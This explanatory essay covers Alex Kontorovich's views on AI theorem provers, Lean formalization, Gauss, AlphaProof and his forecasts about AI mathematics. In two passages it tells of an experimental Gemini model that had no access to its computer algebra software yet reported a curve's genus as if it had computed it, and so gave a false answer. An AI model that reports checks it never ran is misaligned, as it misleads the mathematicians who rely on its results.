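# Alex Kontorovich's views on AI theorem provers and automated mathematical discovery

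## Who is Alex Kontorovich, and why does he want AI proofs checked by computer?

Alex Kontorovich is an American mathematician and a distinguished professor at Rutgers University. He works in analytic number theory, which uses the methods of calculus to study whole numbers, especially primes. Since 2023 he has argued that AI will be useful to research mathematicians only if a computer can check the proofs it produces. He makes this case most fully in *The Shape of Math To Come*, a survey dated September 2025 that he expected to be obsolete almost as soon as it appeared.

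Kontorovich wanted software to check proofs before he had any interest in AI. A proof in his field can run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, smaller results proved along the way. Each lemma holds only while certain parameters stay within certain ranges, and at the end all the ranges have to be compatible. One wrong minus sign can invalidate the main theorem. When he doubts a piece of algebra, he checks it with a program such as Mathematica and never has to look at it again. Around 2020 he went looking for software that would do the same for the logic of a whole paper.

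### Lean, Mathlib and two projects on the primes

Mathematicians call such software an interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant. The user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks each step against the axioms and the results already in its library. Kontorovich uses Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, originally to certify that software has no bugs. Hundreds of volunteers have built Lean's library, Mathlib, which held roughly two million lines of code in September 2025.

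Formalization means putting ordinary mathematics into this language, and it is slow because ordinary proofs leave so much out. Kontorovich illustrates this with the classic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. A textbook needs one paragraph: if √2 = m/n, with m and n not both even, then m² = 2n², so m is even, and it follows that n is even too, a contradiction. A Lean version also has to establish why one may assume that m and n are not both even, and why a whole number that is not of the form 2k must be of the form 2k + 1. Written out with an AI's help, the argument came to 140 lines. (Mathlib already contained the theorem, so one line citing it would have done.)

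His own first project was on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in his field. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and a mathematician working with AI proved it in November 2026. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed. In 2020 Kontorovich and B. Gomes, in a student research program at Rutgers, wrote the hypothesis in Lean. They formalized only the statement, which nobody had yet proved. Even that took many steps. DIMACS REU's *Introduction to Formalization* goes from absolute values to Cauchy sequences, then to the real and complex numbers, the Dirichlet eta function, and finally the hypothesis. The eta function is an alternating version of the zeta series, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, and it converges throughout the region where the interesting zeros lie, so it gives an equivalent statement with less machinery. Mathlib's own version of the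 hypothesis came from David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

In January 2024 Kontorovich and Terence Tao started a larger project, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*. The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x when x is large. Other proof assistants had had proofs of it since 2005, but Mathlib did not. The project's page on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, lists as its aims the theorem with its classical error term (a bound on how far the count of primes can stray from the prediction), related results on primes in arithmetic progressions, and, as a stretch goal, the Chebotarev density theorem. Kontorovich wanted Chebotarev because a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem would need it.

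The project runs on a "blueprint", a map that divides the proof into small statements and shows which depend on which. Volunteers claim one statement at a time. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the log of the Lean community's discussions, Tao asks Kontorovich on January 9, 2026 to try the new system for claiming tasks, and Kontorovich answers "claimed!" six minutes later. The volunteers had proved the theorem itself by April 2024. Work on the sharper versions was slower, with people giving a few hours at weekends, until Kontorovich and two colleagues led a two-week workshop in New York in June 2025. According to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), participants spent five days, eight hours a day, on the outstanding goals of his blueprint, and he put in the last step. Three months later an AI agent finished the strong form. Lichtman and Han (2025), in *Gauss*, present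 this as completing the challenge Kontorovich and Tao had set. Others now build on the code. Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton explain in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* that the company Axiom Math used it, along with Mathlib, as the base for a formal proof about the gaps between primes.

All this gives Kontorovich a stake in the question. He sits on the strategic advisory board of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023, as he discloses in his 2025 paper. Lean FRO takes money from companies with an interest in AI. Its *About* page lists a first donation from the AI firm Harmonic in February 2026 and a record donation from Amazon that July, and an older list from Lean FRO puts employees of Amazon and Google on the same board as Kontorovich. He is also on the advisory board of Quanta Magazine, according to a note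 under Quanta's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the transcript of a July 2026 panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. On that panel, he told the audience that he belongs to a team building open-source models to solve and formalize mathematics. The Simons Foundation supports both Quanta and Lean FRO, hosted the 2025 workshop, and has given Kontorovich a fellowship. His argument should be judged on its merits, but with the knowledge that Lean and much of his work since 2020 would matter less if mathematicians came to trust AI proofs without a formal check.

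### Why a proof is a bad fit for a language model

By 2025 Kontorovich had decided that people alone would never formalize enough mathematics. He still could not state most of the theorems he cares about in Lean, let alone prove them, because Mathlib lacked the groundwork. New mathematics and formal libraries both grow exponentially, but as far as he could tell, mathematics grows at a faster rate, so the libraries would never catch up. He therefore wants AI, first of all to formalize mathematics. By his own account, he first wanted to do research, then wanted enough formalization to do research, and then wanted enough AI to do enough formalization.

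Kontorovich distrusts AI that writes proofs in ordinary prose without a computer check, because of how large language models (LLMs), the programs that chatbots run on, produce text. He defines an LLM as a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (roughly, a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. For a sentence from a Harry Potter novel that breaks off after "how to", the function might give "destroy" 20%, "find" 7% and "sandwich" 0.003%. The chatbot picks one token, often at random according to those odds, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until it picks a token that means stop. Each random choice changes the odds for every later one.

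A long poem can survive one badly chosen word. A proof with a false step in the middle may establish nothing at all. Suppose, then, that an LLM gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, that the argument has 1,000 steps, and that success at one step is independent of success at the others. The chance that the whole argument is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%,

or about 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but small changes to the inputs change the answer greatly. With n steps and a small error rate p, the chance of success is close to e^(−np), so it depends on np, the expected number of errors. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 steps contain ten expected errors. At 99.99%, they contain 0.1, and the proof succeeds about 90% of the time. With 10,000 steps at that accuracy, the chance of success drops to about 37%. Near the end of his paper, Kontorovich repeats the argument with 99.99% accuracy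 per step and "thousands" of steps. At 3,000 steps, the chance of success is roughly 74%, which is too low for a theorem one means to rely on but far higher than 1 in 23,000.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model that writes 99 out of 100 proofs without error and gets every line of the other one wrong also has 99% accuracy per step, and its success rate over 1,000 steps is 99%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, with more errors at the hard steps, so we can't infer much from accuracy per step without knowing how the errors cluster.

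Errors can also be caught. Suppose a second program reads every step, spots 99% of the mistakes and sends those steps back for another try. About one bad step in 10,000 now slips through, and the same 99% model completes 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time. The checker could be another LLM instead of a theorem prover, provided it is that accurate and does not share the first one's blind spots. Kontorovich knows that his argument assumes a "pure" chatbot with no tools. When he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for the value of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, it wrote and ran a short program and returned the exact answer. He also grants that models may go from 100 reliable steps to 10,000, and that the problem may disappear entirely as they improve. Systems working purely in prose had already reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The compounding argument therefore applies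 mainly to long chains of unchecked guesses.

### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich's better argument assumes that AI will improve. Suppose that within a decade an AI writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct and worth having and one contains an error, perhaps a case its proof does not cover. Kontorovich would not rely on that AI. He would have to read all 100 papers to find the flawed one, and checking a proof at the frontier of research may be nearly as hard as finding it. He would spend most of his time confirming correct work and might still miss the error. He would, however, enthusiastically use an AI that produced ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof.

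The fast machine writes 36,500 papers a year, of which 365 are flawed, so Kontorovich is turning down about 36,000 correct papers in favor of ten. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the papers will be used. He agrees that the fast machine's papers would be worth mining for ideas and conjectures, but building on them is riskier. If a new result rests on 50 of them, each 99% reliable, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 60%. If those 50 rest on 450 others from the same machine, the chance that all 500 are sound is under 1%.

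A more reliable machine helps here too. If each paper is 99.99% likely to be correct, the chance that 50 of them are all correct is 99.5%. Kontorovich maintains that even 99.999% would not be enough, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable in mathematics. That goes too far, since mathematicians have always built on a literature that contains errors. But part of his argument still holds at 99.99%, because the machine still produces three or four flawed papers a year and readers have no way to tell which ones they are from the overall reliability rate.

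At present the odds are much worse than in the thought experiment. In July 2026 Kontorovich guessed that an AI given 1,000 open problems might solve 1% of them, and he said that the solutions people were announcing ranged from real ones to "complete abject nonsense". If such a system offered a confident proof for all 1,000, and a careful referee caught 95% of the bad ones, about 50 wrong proofs would pass along with the 10 right ones. Five in six of the proofs that passed would then be wrong. Few referees are eager to do this work. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said on the same Quanta Magazine panel that he was not going to check the AI-written proofs that strangers email him. Correct work can also be a burden. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settles an old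 question in geometry. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that he found the paper, which was nearly 100 pages long and written using Claude, very poorly written.

One objection is that human papers are full of mistakes too. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe ordinary published proofs as having gaps, relying on what the community already knows, and often containing small errors. Kontorovich accepts that 99% accuracy may already be better than the published literature, but he argues that readers can judge a human paper before they check it, by how well the author writes, whether the techniques look standard, how the awkward cases come out, and whether the claims are plausible. Such signs let experts recognize Yitang Zhang's proof of bounded gaps between primes as serious work, though few had heard of him. A hundred papers a day from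 one source, however, all look alike. Kontorovich also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, who feels less inclined to read an AI's paper because its author is "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible", whereas a human author would believe it to be true.

This answer is good but incomplete. A single source has a track record, and after a few thousand papers readers would know its error rate far better than any human author's. A harder problem for Kontorovich is that readers can now use AI to help them find the flawed papers. On November 20, 2026, Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that was meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that within hours people using AI models had reported problems in it, without a formal proof. If an AI referee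 caught 99% of flawed papers, the chance that all 50 papers in the foundation are correct would rise from 60% to 99.5%. If it shared the author's blind spots and caught only half, the chance would be about 78%. A completed formal proof rules out errors for the statement as written, but a referee's failure to find errors does not. The disagreement therefore depends on how independent AI referees are of AI authors, which Kontorovich's 2025 paper does not discuss.

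Mathematicians don't have to choose between Kontorovich's two machines. They could take the 100 papers a day and formalize only those they want to build on. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning research papers into Lean, does this with two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. They were chosen partly because AI had helped find the proofs, and according to the paper, the guarantee for such proofs has to come from a formal version rather than the prose. Formalizing on demand was still hard in June 2026. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

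A reader still has work to do when a proof has a formal certificate. Kontorovich welcomes the ten papers a year only if he can read the formal statements well enough to be sure they mean what he intends, since a prover will certify the wrong theorem just as readily. Someone also has to run the checker. Google DeepMind staff told him about an experimental version of Gemini that wrote correct code to compute the genus of a curve (a whole number that describes its shape) and reported that the genus was one. The mathematicians who had asked knew that it was two. A safety setting had cut off the model's access to outside software, so the code had never run and the reported answer was a guess.

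The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of this in practice. Alpöge, working with Claude, released it on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost fourteen years at fifty pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Torres notes that their checks match four questions Buzzard had posted the week before: whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking. To guard against such a bug, they ran several independent checkers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that all of them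 would have to be wrong for the proof to fail.

In 2022 the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, which Kontorovich then edited, ran a special issue on theorem provers. The issue led him to think about the two criteria for judging a journal paper, whether it is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness. It can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, he told the Simons Foundation in 2026, but mathematicians still have to decide what they care about.

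## What does he think AI provers can and cannot do?

By September 2025 Kontorovich had watched an AI prove small, precisely stated goals in Lean, and he expected such systems to get much better at it. He trusted them less to write the statements themselves, and he did not think they could yet produce code that other mathematicians could build on. He based both his hopes and his doubts on the state of Mathlib.

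### The library gap

Before anyone can state a theorem in Lean, someone has to define every object in it, and this groundwork can take far longer than writing the statement. The Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal balls, fits in a sentence, but Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that its formalization took eleven years because people had to build a web of definitions and lemmas around it.

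Kontorovich believes that mathematics grows at a rate δ and formal libraries at a slower rate ε. If so, the formalized share of mathematics shrinks like e^(−(δ−ε)t), even as Mathlib gets longer. To catch up soon, formal libraries would have to grow much faster than mathematics. If Mathlib covered 1% of mathematics (an invented figure) and grew ten percentage points a year faster than mathematics does, catching up would take ln(100)/0.10 years, or about 46. With an advantage of sixty points, it would take less than eight.

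Kontorovich wants Mathlib to grow to 100 million lines or more, but the new code also has to be good. Lean should still respond within a few seconds of each new line, and someone who works with manifolds, groups and algebraic geometry at once must be able to load all three libraries without their names or conventions clashing.

### Quasi-autoformalization

In *Discussion* in January 2026, Kontorovich replied to Huschenbeth (2026) by distinguishing three tasks that people often conflate. "Auto-translation" turns an informal statement into Lean. "Autoformalization" translates both a statement and its proof in one go. "Quasi-autoformalization" is autoformalization with occasional human intervention, and he wrote that this would be enough for his purposes.

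Kontorovich first drew the scheme in May 2025, over lunch at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with Thomas Hubert, a leader of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof project, and two leaders of the open-source Goedel Prover. It has four cooperating agents, which he demonstrates on the textbook proof that √2 is irrational, using Claude for most of the work.

The Decomposer breaks the textbook's paragraph into steps small enough to formalize. Claude produced eleven, including the step that if k² is even, then k is even. The Translator then writes each step in Lean as an intermediate claim, with the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean accepts this placeholder, so the user gets an outline of the whole argument before anyone has proved any of it. The Solver tries to replace every "sorry" with a real proof. When it fails, the Conductor has to work out why. It sends a goal that is too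 hard back to the Decomposer and a mistranslated one back to the Translator, or it asks the human.

Kontorovich helped a little with the finished 140 lines. The Conductor's other duty is to search Mathlib, and a search here would have found irrational_sqrt_two, the theorem that makes those lines unnecessary. A system that skips the search writes pages of code that nobody needs. Gauss, the agent Kontorovich discusses next, later did this on a larger scale.

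### AlphaProof and the zeta function

The day before that lunch, Kontorovich and Hubert had tried AlphaProof on unfinished tasks from the prime number project that Kontorovich runs with Terence Tao. One task was to show that the zeta function has absolute value at least 1 at every point close enough to s = 1, other than s = 1 itself. A mathematician sees this immediately because the function has a pole there, so it grows without bound near that point. Mathlib already contained the precise result that (s − 1)ζ(s) tends to 1 as s tends to 1.

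AlphaProof found a proof of about twenty lines, which Kontorovich calls "barely comprehensible, even to an expert human formalizer". The underlying idea is simple. Suppose there were points s as close to 1 as you like with |ζ(s)| < 1. Along a sequence of such points approaching 1, the size of (s − 1)ζ(s) is at most |s − 1|, so (s − 1)ζ(s) tends to 0. By Mathlib's theorem it tends to 1, which is a contradiction. AlphaProof's version takes a needless detour through the compactness of closed balls, and one of its variables is named "and". Kontorovich didn't mind, because he knew the claim was true and had no plans to put the code into Mathlib. Once Lean accepted the proof, he moved on.

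The result impressed him even more because, as he understood it, AlphaProof had trained only on high-school olympiad problems, which never involve limits or complex analysis. But the proof calls Mathlib's lemmas on compactness, limits and the zeta function by name, so AlphaProof must also have had access to the library, either in training or during the search. He attributes AlphaProof's strange style to a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which the system improves by playing mathematics against itself.

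AlphaProof helped Kontorovich most by looking for a proof and a disproof of each goal at the same time. DeepMind had built this feature for a different purpose, which by his account was to handle the many olympiad problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. If a problem asks for all whole numbers with some property, "the set of all whole numbers with that property" is correct but useless, so somebody has to propose a specific set before the formal work can start. A language model proposes about 100 candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refutes about 98 of them and then concentrates on the rest.

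In tests on the prime number project, AlphaProof disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements Kontorovich had written. Usually he could see at once which assumption he had left out, so he added it and tried again. With a prover that looked only for proofs, he would have had no way to tell a false statement from one that was hard to prove.

### Gauss and the prime number theorem

In September 2025, Gauss, an AI agent from Math, Inc. (previously called Morph AI), finished formalizing the strong form of the prime number theorem. *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that the work took three weeks and came to about 25,000 lines of Lean, with more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. Kontorovich took this as a sign that his scheme could work. He described the mathematician Jared Lichtman as the Decomposer and said Gauss did the translating and solving autonomously.

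"Autonomously" slightly overstates Gauss's independence. Answering the Lean community's questions for the company in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) explained that people wrote the blueprint and added intermediate statements whenever Gauss got stuck, so one step about an antiderivative ended up with its own network of lemmas. They also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Gauss had formalized some lemmas incorrectly, and in later steps it sometimes skipped these and sometimes used them. The last part of the proof adapted files from Kontorovich and Tao's project. People therefore intervened at the translation stage too, which still fits Kontorovich's definition of "quasi".

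In that discussion, Kontorovich first called Gauss's proof a great achievement with "many caveats". Another participant, Jason Rute, added a caveat about speed. Gauss took three weeks, compared with the roughly 18 months he gave for the volunteers' whole project, but the volunteers were not Lean experts and were there partly to learn.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Kontorovich traces one class of such errors to division by zero. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. With this "junk value", the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, and users don't have to keep proving that c is not zero. Other rules, such as (a/b) × b = a, still require that b ≠ 0.

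The Archimedean property of the real numbers is that for every positive number ε, there is a natural number N such that 1/N is less than ε. Typed into Lean exactly that way, the statement is trivial to prove. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which is less than ε, so it accepts a proof that uses N = 0. The statement should have required N to be positive.

The zeta function has a junk value as well, at s = 1, where the true function has none. Had that value been 0, the Riemann hypothesis in its usual wording would have been false in Lean, because s = 1 would count as a zero and its real part is not 1/2. Kontorovich imagines an AI announcing that it has refuted the hypothesis, with a petabyte of incomprehensible proof that boils down to ζ(1) = 0. Luckily, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built Mathlib's zeta function, followed the junk value through the definition and found that ζ(1) is not zero.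 (It comes to about −0.98.)

AlphaProof's search for disproofs would not have helped with the Archimedean example, because the flawed statement is true. Kontorovich's own project had the same problem in January 2026. AlphaProof very quickly proved what was meant to be an inequality the project needed, but a contributor then noticed that it was the wrong one. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) explains that Lean had treated the divisions as divisions of natural numbers, which round down, so the exponent 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated the statement, and Tao blamed himself for reviewing it too lightly. He thought a human formalizer might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy to prove.

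### The dispute with Christian Szegedy

Kontorovich raised these problems with Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss and was an early advocate of automatic formalization. Szegedy shocked him by replying that it doesn't matter if the formal statements and definitions are wrong, and asking, "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?"

Szegedy meant that mathematicians correct their definitions and statements over time. Kontorovich illustrates the point with the history of open sets, which mathematicians first studied on the real line and then in any space with a notion of distance, until Felix Hausdorff showed that they didn't need distance. The first statement of the Poincaré conjecture also needed correcting. Szegedy thinks that people will discover a wrong formal statement as soon as they try to use it, and that a wrong statement nobody uses does no harm. Szegedy concludes that mathematicians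 don't have to learn Lean and can leave formalization to the machines.

Some of Kontorovich's own material supports this. Anyone who uses the flawed Archimedean property to prove that 1/n tends to 0 will get stuck, because the step from n ≥ N to 1/n ≤ 1/N fails when N is 0. Tao likewise expected that his project would have caught the bad inequality when somebody tried to apply it, provided that the final theorems were stated correctly. But use within a project can't test the statement of its final theorem, because nothing else in the project depends on it. If the theorem is a famous conjecture, news of the proof will spread long before anybody builds on it. Szegedy's team checked Gauss's critical statements by hand rather than relying on later use to expose errors.

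Kontorovich thinks he must take personal responsibility for every formal statement he relies on, whether he or a machine wrote it. He supports this with a secondhand story about a Gemini model that guessed the genus of a curve instead of computing it. In his retelling, Gemini had been trained to report the output of Sage, a computer algebra program, so when Sage was switched off, it answered as if it had run the code.

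The story is a weak answer to Szegedy. It shows that a model's report of a check doesn't prove the check took place, but running Lean yourself solves that problem and doesn't require knowing what the statements mean. Kontorovich and Szegedy disagree about what remains after Lean has run. The ζ(1) example is a better argument on that point, because a mistake can stay hidden for a long time in a proof that nobody can read.

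In his January 2026 reply to Huschenbeth, Kontorovich called Szegedy's view "very interesting to ponder" and described Szegedy's proposed test for a formal theory, which is whether, over the long term, it lets us prove everything we want to be true and nothing else. In his 2025 paper, he suggests that the choice between the two positions may be a matter of temperament.

### Canonization and the sphere-packing proof

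A formal proof can have exactly the right statement and still be useless to everyone except its author. Making it useful to others takes what Kontorovich calls canonization. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes his definition: "taking a local, one-off formalization and turning it into library mathematics". The result has to be general, efficient and compatible with the rest of the library, which often requires changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Kontorovich calls this work extremely difficult.

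People also struggle to write proofs good enough for Mathlib. On slides from 2025, Kontorovich admits that his own project's proof of the prime number theorem was not there yet. Gauss's version was further off. In the discussion that Poiroux opened, Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the two Lean keywords that bundle related data into a new concept and found neither. David Renshaw ran an automatic search and found lemmas that duplicated others or followed trivially from results in Mathlib, which is the √2 mistake again. The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025) asked in *Merging with Morph* for a volunteer to merge the new work into his project. He guessed that the project would need only about 1,000 of Gauss's 22,000 lines, those for a single missing theorem in complex analysis.

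The larger test came in February 2026. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska had solved the sphere-packing problem in dimension 8 by proving that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one based on a lattice called E₈. That arrangement fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that if a function and its Fourier transform satisfy certain sign conditions, the function gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska found a "magic" function whose limit is exactly π⁴/384. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof in Lean.

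In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe how Gauss completed their proof in five days. It started from their blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, and ended with 80,000 lines. One of the hard gaps it filled was the proof that the Fourier transform leaves the two parts of the magic function unchanged, up to a sign. A second pass cut the code to 60,000 lines, which was harder than finding the proof. Gauss had repeated patterns instead of factoring out reusable lemmas. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and elsewhere it proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. These criticisms are more credible because Poiroux, of Math, Inc., is one of the paper's authors.

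The Lean community examined the code as soon as the news was out. In a thread that Hariharan opened on February 23 (*Discussion for Autoformalization*, 2026), Kevin Buzzard asked whether Gauss had made any definitions of its own. Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, had another AI list them. It counted 161, nearly all very basic, and Birkbeck thought people had written all the key ones. A useful definition in Mathlib comes with an interface, a set of lemmas that let others use it without going back to the details of how it was defined. Birkbeck found one definition by Gauss with the beginnings of an interface, but it was a less general copy of something already in Mathlib. He thought AI systems still had difficulty doing anything more generally than the task required.

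The same thread shows that shorter code is not necessarily canonical. Gauss had proved a general result about spaces of modular forms that the theorem did not strictly need but Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. The pass that shortened the code deleted that result. When Birkbeck mentioned this, Poiroux restored it within the hour.

Math, Inc. then had Gauss formalize Viazovska's companion theorem in dimension 24. Poiroux told Scientific American that for this one "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks and that the combined length was about 200,000 lines. So by early 2026 Gauss could also do the Decomposer's job, at least for a well-written paper.

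Many people in the Lean community were angry. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and build up the library along the way. Part of the work was going to be a student's undergraduate thesis. Bessis quotes Patrick Massot, an expert in formalization, who expected AI companies to turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Bessis argues that nobody would earn credit for cleaning up after Math, Inc., because the company had already taken the credit for the first formalization, and that the best models at that time could barely canonize anything.

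Poiroux conceded part of this, telling Scientific American that in their excitement he and his colleagues had not fully considered the consequences. He said he could see why it looked as if they had kept their progress secret, and he promised to be more careful in future. The company also stayed to help. By April 2026, Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, were bringing the dimension 8 part of the code up to Mathlib's standard, although Bessis describes the code as orphaned. They were still working out whether Gauss had followed the proof they intended, and thought they might replace parts of it.

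Since then, others have looked for a standard between Mathlib's and unedited machine output. In his May slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) ranks formal proofs in four levels, from highest to lowest quality: canonical (such as Mathlib), publication, prototype, and "bare proof", which establishes only that a theorem is true. He puts the project he shares with Kontorovich at publication level, one step below Mathlib. Tau Ceti, a library for AI-written formalizations under human direction, is meant to be general and reusable, but its founders say they are not trying to curate and digest mathematics as Mathlib's human authors do.

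Other people have started to build on such code. The Reservoir package *ErdosUnitDistance* formally disproves a form of Paul Erdős's conjecture on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. It depends on Mathlib, Tau Ceti and Kontorovich's prime number project. AI-written mathematics can therefore be reusable before anyone has canonized it, at least when people decide what goes into the library. This falls short of Kontorovich's 2025 request that AI learn to write polished code that fits into Mathlib itself.

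## What did he predict, and what has happened since?

Kontorovich made his forecasts between 2023 and 2026. When he has been wrong, he has usually underestimated AI. His biggest error was about the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in his field.

### The 2023 notes

*Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* is Kontorovich's write-up of a lecture he gave at a 2023 US National Academies workshop. He started with possible goals, which he called Holy Grails. One was for AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and another was for it to do "Alien math", inventing its own definitions, conjectures and theorems far beyond what people could follow. He considered both "distant science fiction".

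He thought a more modest goal was within reach in the medium term. A mathematician would ask a chatbot about a lemma, and the chatbot would go back and forth with Lean, then explain what it could prove and supply a formal certificate. He was right about this. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude wrote a paper on the zeta function and worked with an Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, on a Lean version. Anthropic reports that the Lean version passes the standard validation tool.

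The forecast about alien math is still undecided. In 2023 Kontorovich asked whether AI could discover anything like perfectoid spaces, a concept that reshaped arithmetic geometry in the 2010s. AI's best-known results so far answer questions that people posed. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to draw heavily on theories that people built. Torres reports that Terence Tao, on a first look, found much of arithmetic geometry in the proof, along with much of the Langlands program, a web of results and conjectures linking number theory to other fields. The code may contain new concepts, but mathematicians would have to extract them and find them useful, which can take a very long time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026, Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, described how mathematicians worked on the ideas behind group theory for about a century before agreeing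 on their worth.

That same month, on Quanta Magazine's panel, Kontorovich described a stricter test of machine originality, which he thinks Peter Sarnak is popularizing. Researchers would give an AI a theorem prover's rules of inference and no library, much as AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, and see whether it ever finds a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Prose and formal data

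In the first of the notes' numbered conjectures, Kontorovich did not expect LLMs that learn from natural language alone to reason "reliably at the level of professional mathematics". He already relied on the contrast between art, which survives small flaws, and proof, which may not. He added that OpenAI, Google and other groups "much smarter than me" were trying to prove him wrong.

They have at least shown that a language model can do professional-level mathematics in prose. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The AI drafted a 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity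 learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the paper was correct, although James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it.

A better defense of Kontorovich rests on the word "reliably", since AI systems were still producing confident nonsense alongside real proofs in July 2026. Even a formal check doesn't always confirm the written proof. In October, as Torres reports, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the 166-page written one, so the Lean code may establish the theorem without showing that the written argument is correct.

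The word "alone" also makes the conjecture hard to test. Companies train their models on problems whose answers a computer can check, as well as on natural language, so the leading models' results don't cleanly show what natural language alone can do. Sanderson and his host discuss this training method on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Kontorovich underestimated the level that language models would reach, but the conjecture as he worded it is undecided and may stay that way.

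He also conjectured that a shortage of formalized mathematics was holding back AI proof assistance. Chatbots had trained on trillions of data points, while he estimated that the formal libraries held perhaps 10 million. He presented as a mock theorem, with the proof "The proof is obvious", the claim that people alone would never write a trillion lines of formal mathematics, so machines would have to help.

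This forecast looks mostly wrong. AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad by September 2025, when Mathlib had only about two million lines. The huge formal proofs came later, from models that were already good at mathematics. It is hard to know how much machine-written Lean the companies used in training, so formal data may have mattered more than Mathlib's size suggests. But AlphaProof, which improved through self-play, shows how a prover can help with training by judging attempts, even when there are few human proofs. Kontorovich was right that people would need machines to do most of the formalizing.

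### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students with six problems over two days. Kontorovich gave AI's record in September 2025. In 2023 no system could score a single point. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry program, AlphaGeometry, together finished one point short of gold. Sanderson puts this partly down to the draw. The geometry program needed 19 seconds for its problem, but that year's paper had two problems in combinatorics, AI's weakest subject, and only one in geometry. In 2025 several systems reached gold-medal scores, about half of them using formal methods and half working in prose. (DeepMind's prose system still called on a specialist program for geometry.)

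Kontorovich predicted that by summer 2026 the number of leading AI systems in the competition would return to zero, because the problems would have become too easy to be worth the companies' time. Open-source models might still take part.

In July 2026 he recalled this forecast on the Quanta Magazine panel and said that he could now "push a button on GPT 5.6 and get perfect scores". He also pointed out that nobody had ever given these companies medals and that they were awarding them to themselves. So he was right that the contest would become trivial for the best models. He did not say whether every leading company had stayed away, which leaves that half of the forecast undecided.

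### Mathlib and the autumn formalizations

In the same 2025 paper, Kontorovich estimated that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), Mathlib could be large enough for mathematicians in many core areas to state a new theorem in Lean with very little groundwork. His estimate assumed sustained help from AI.

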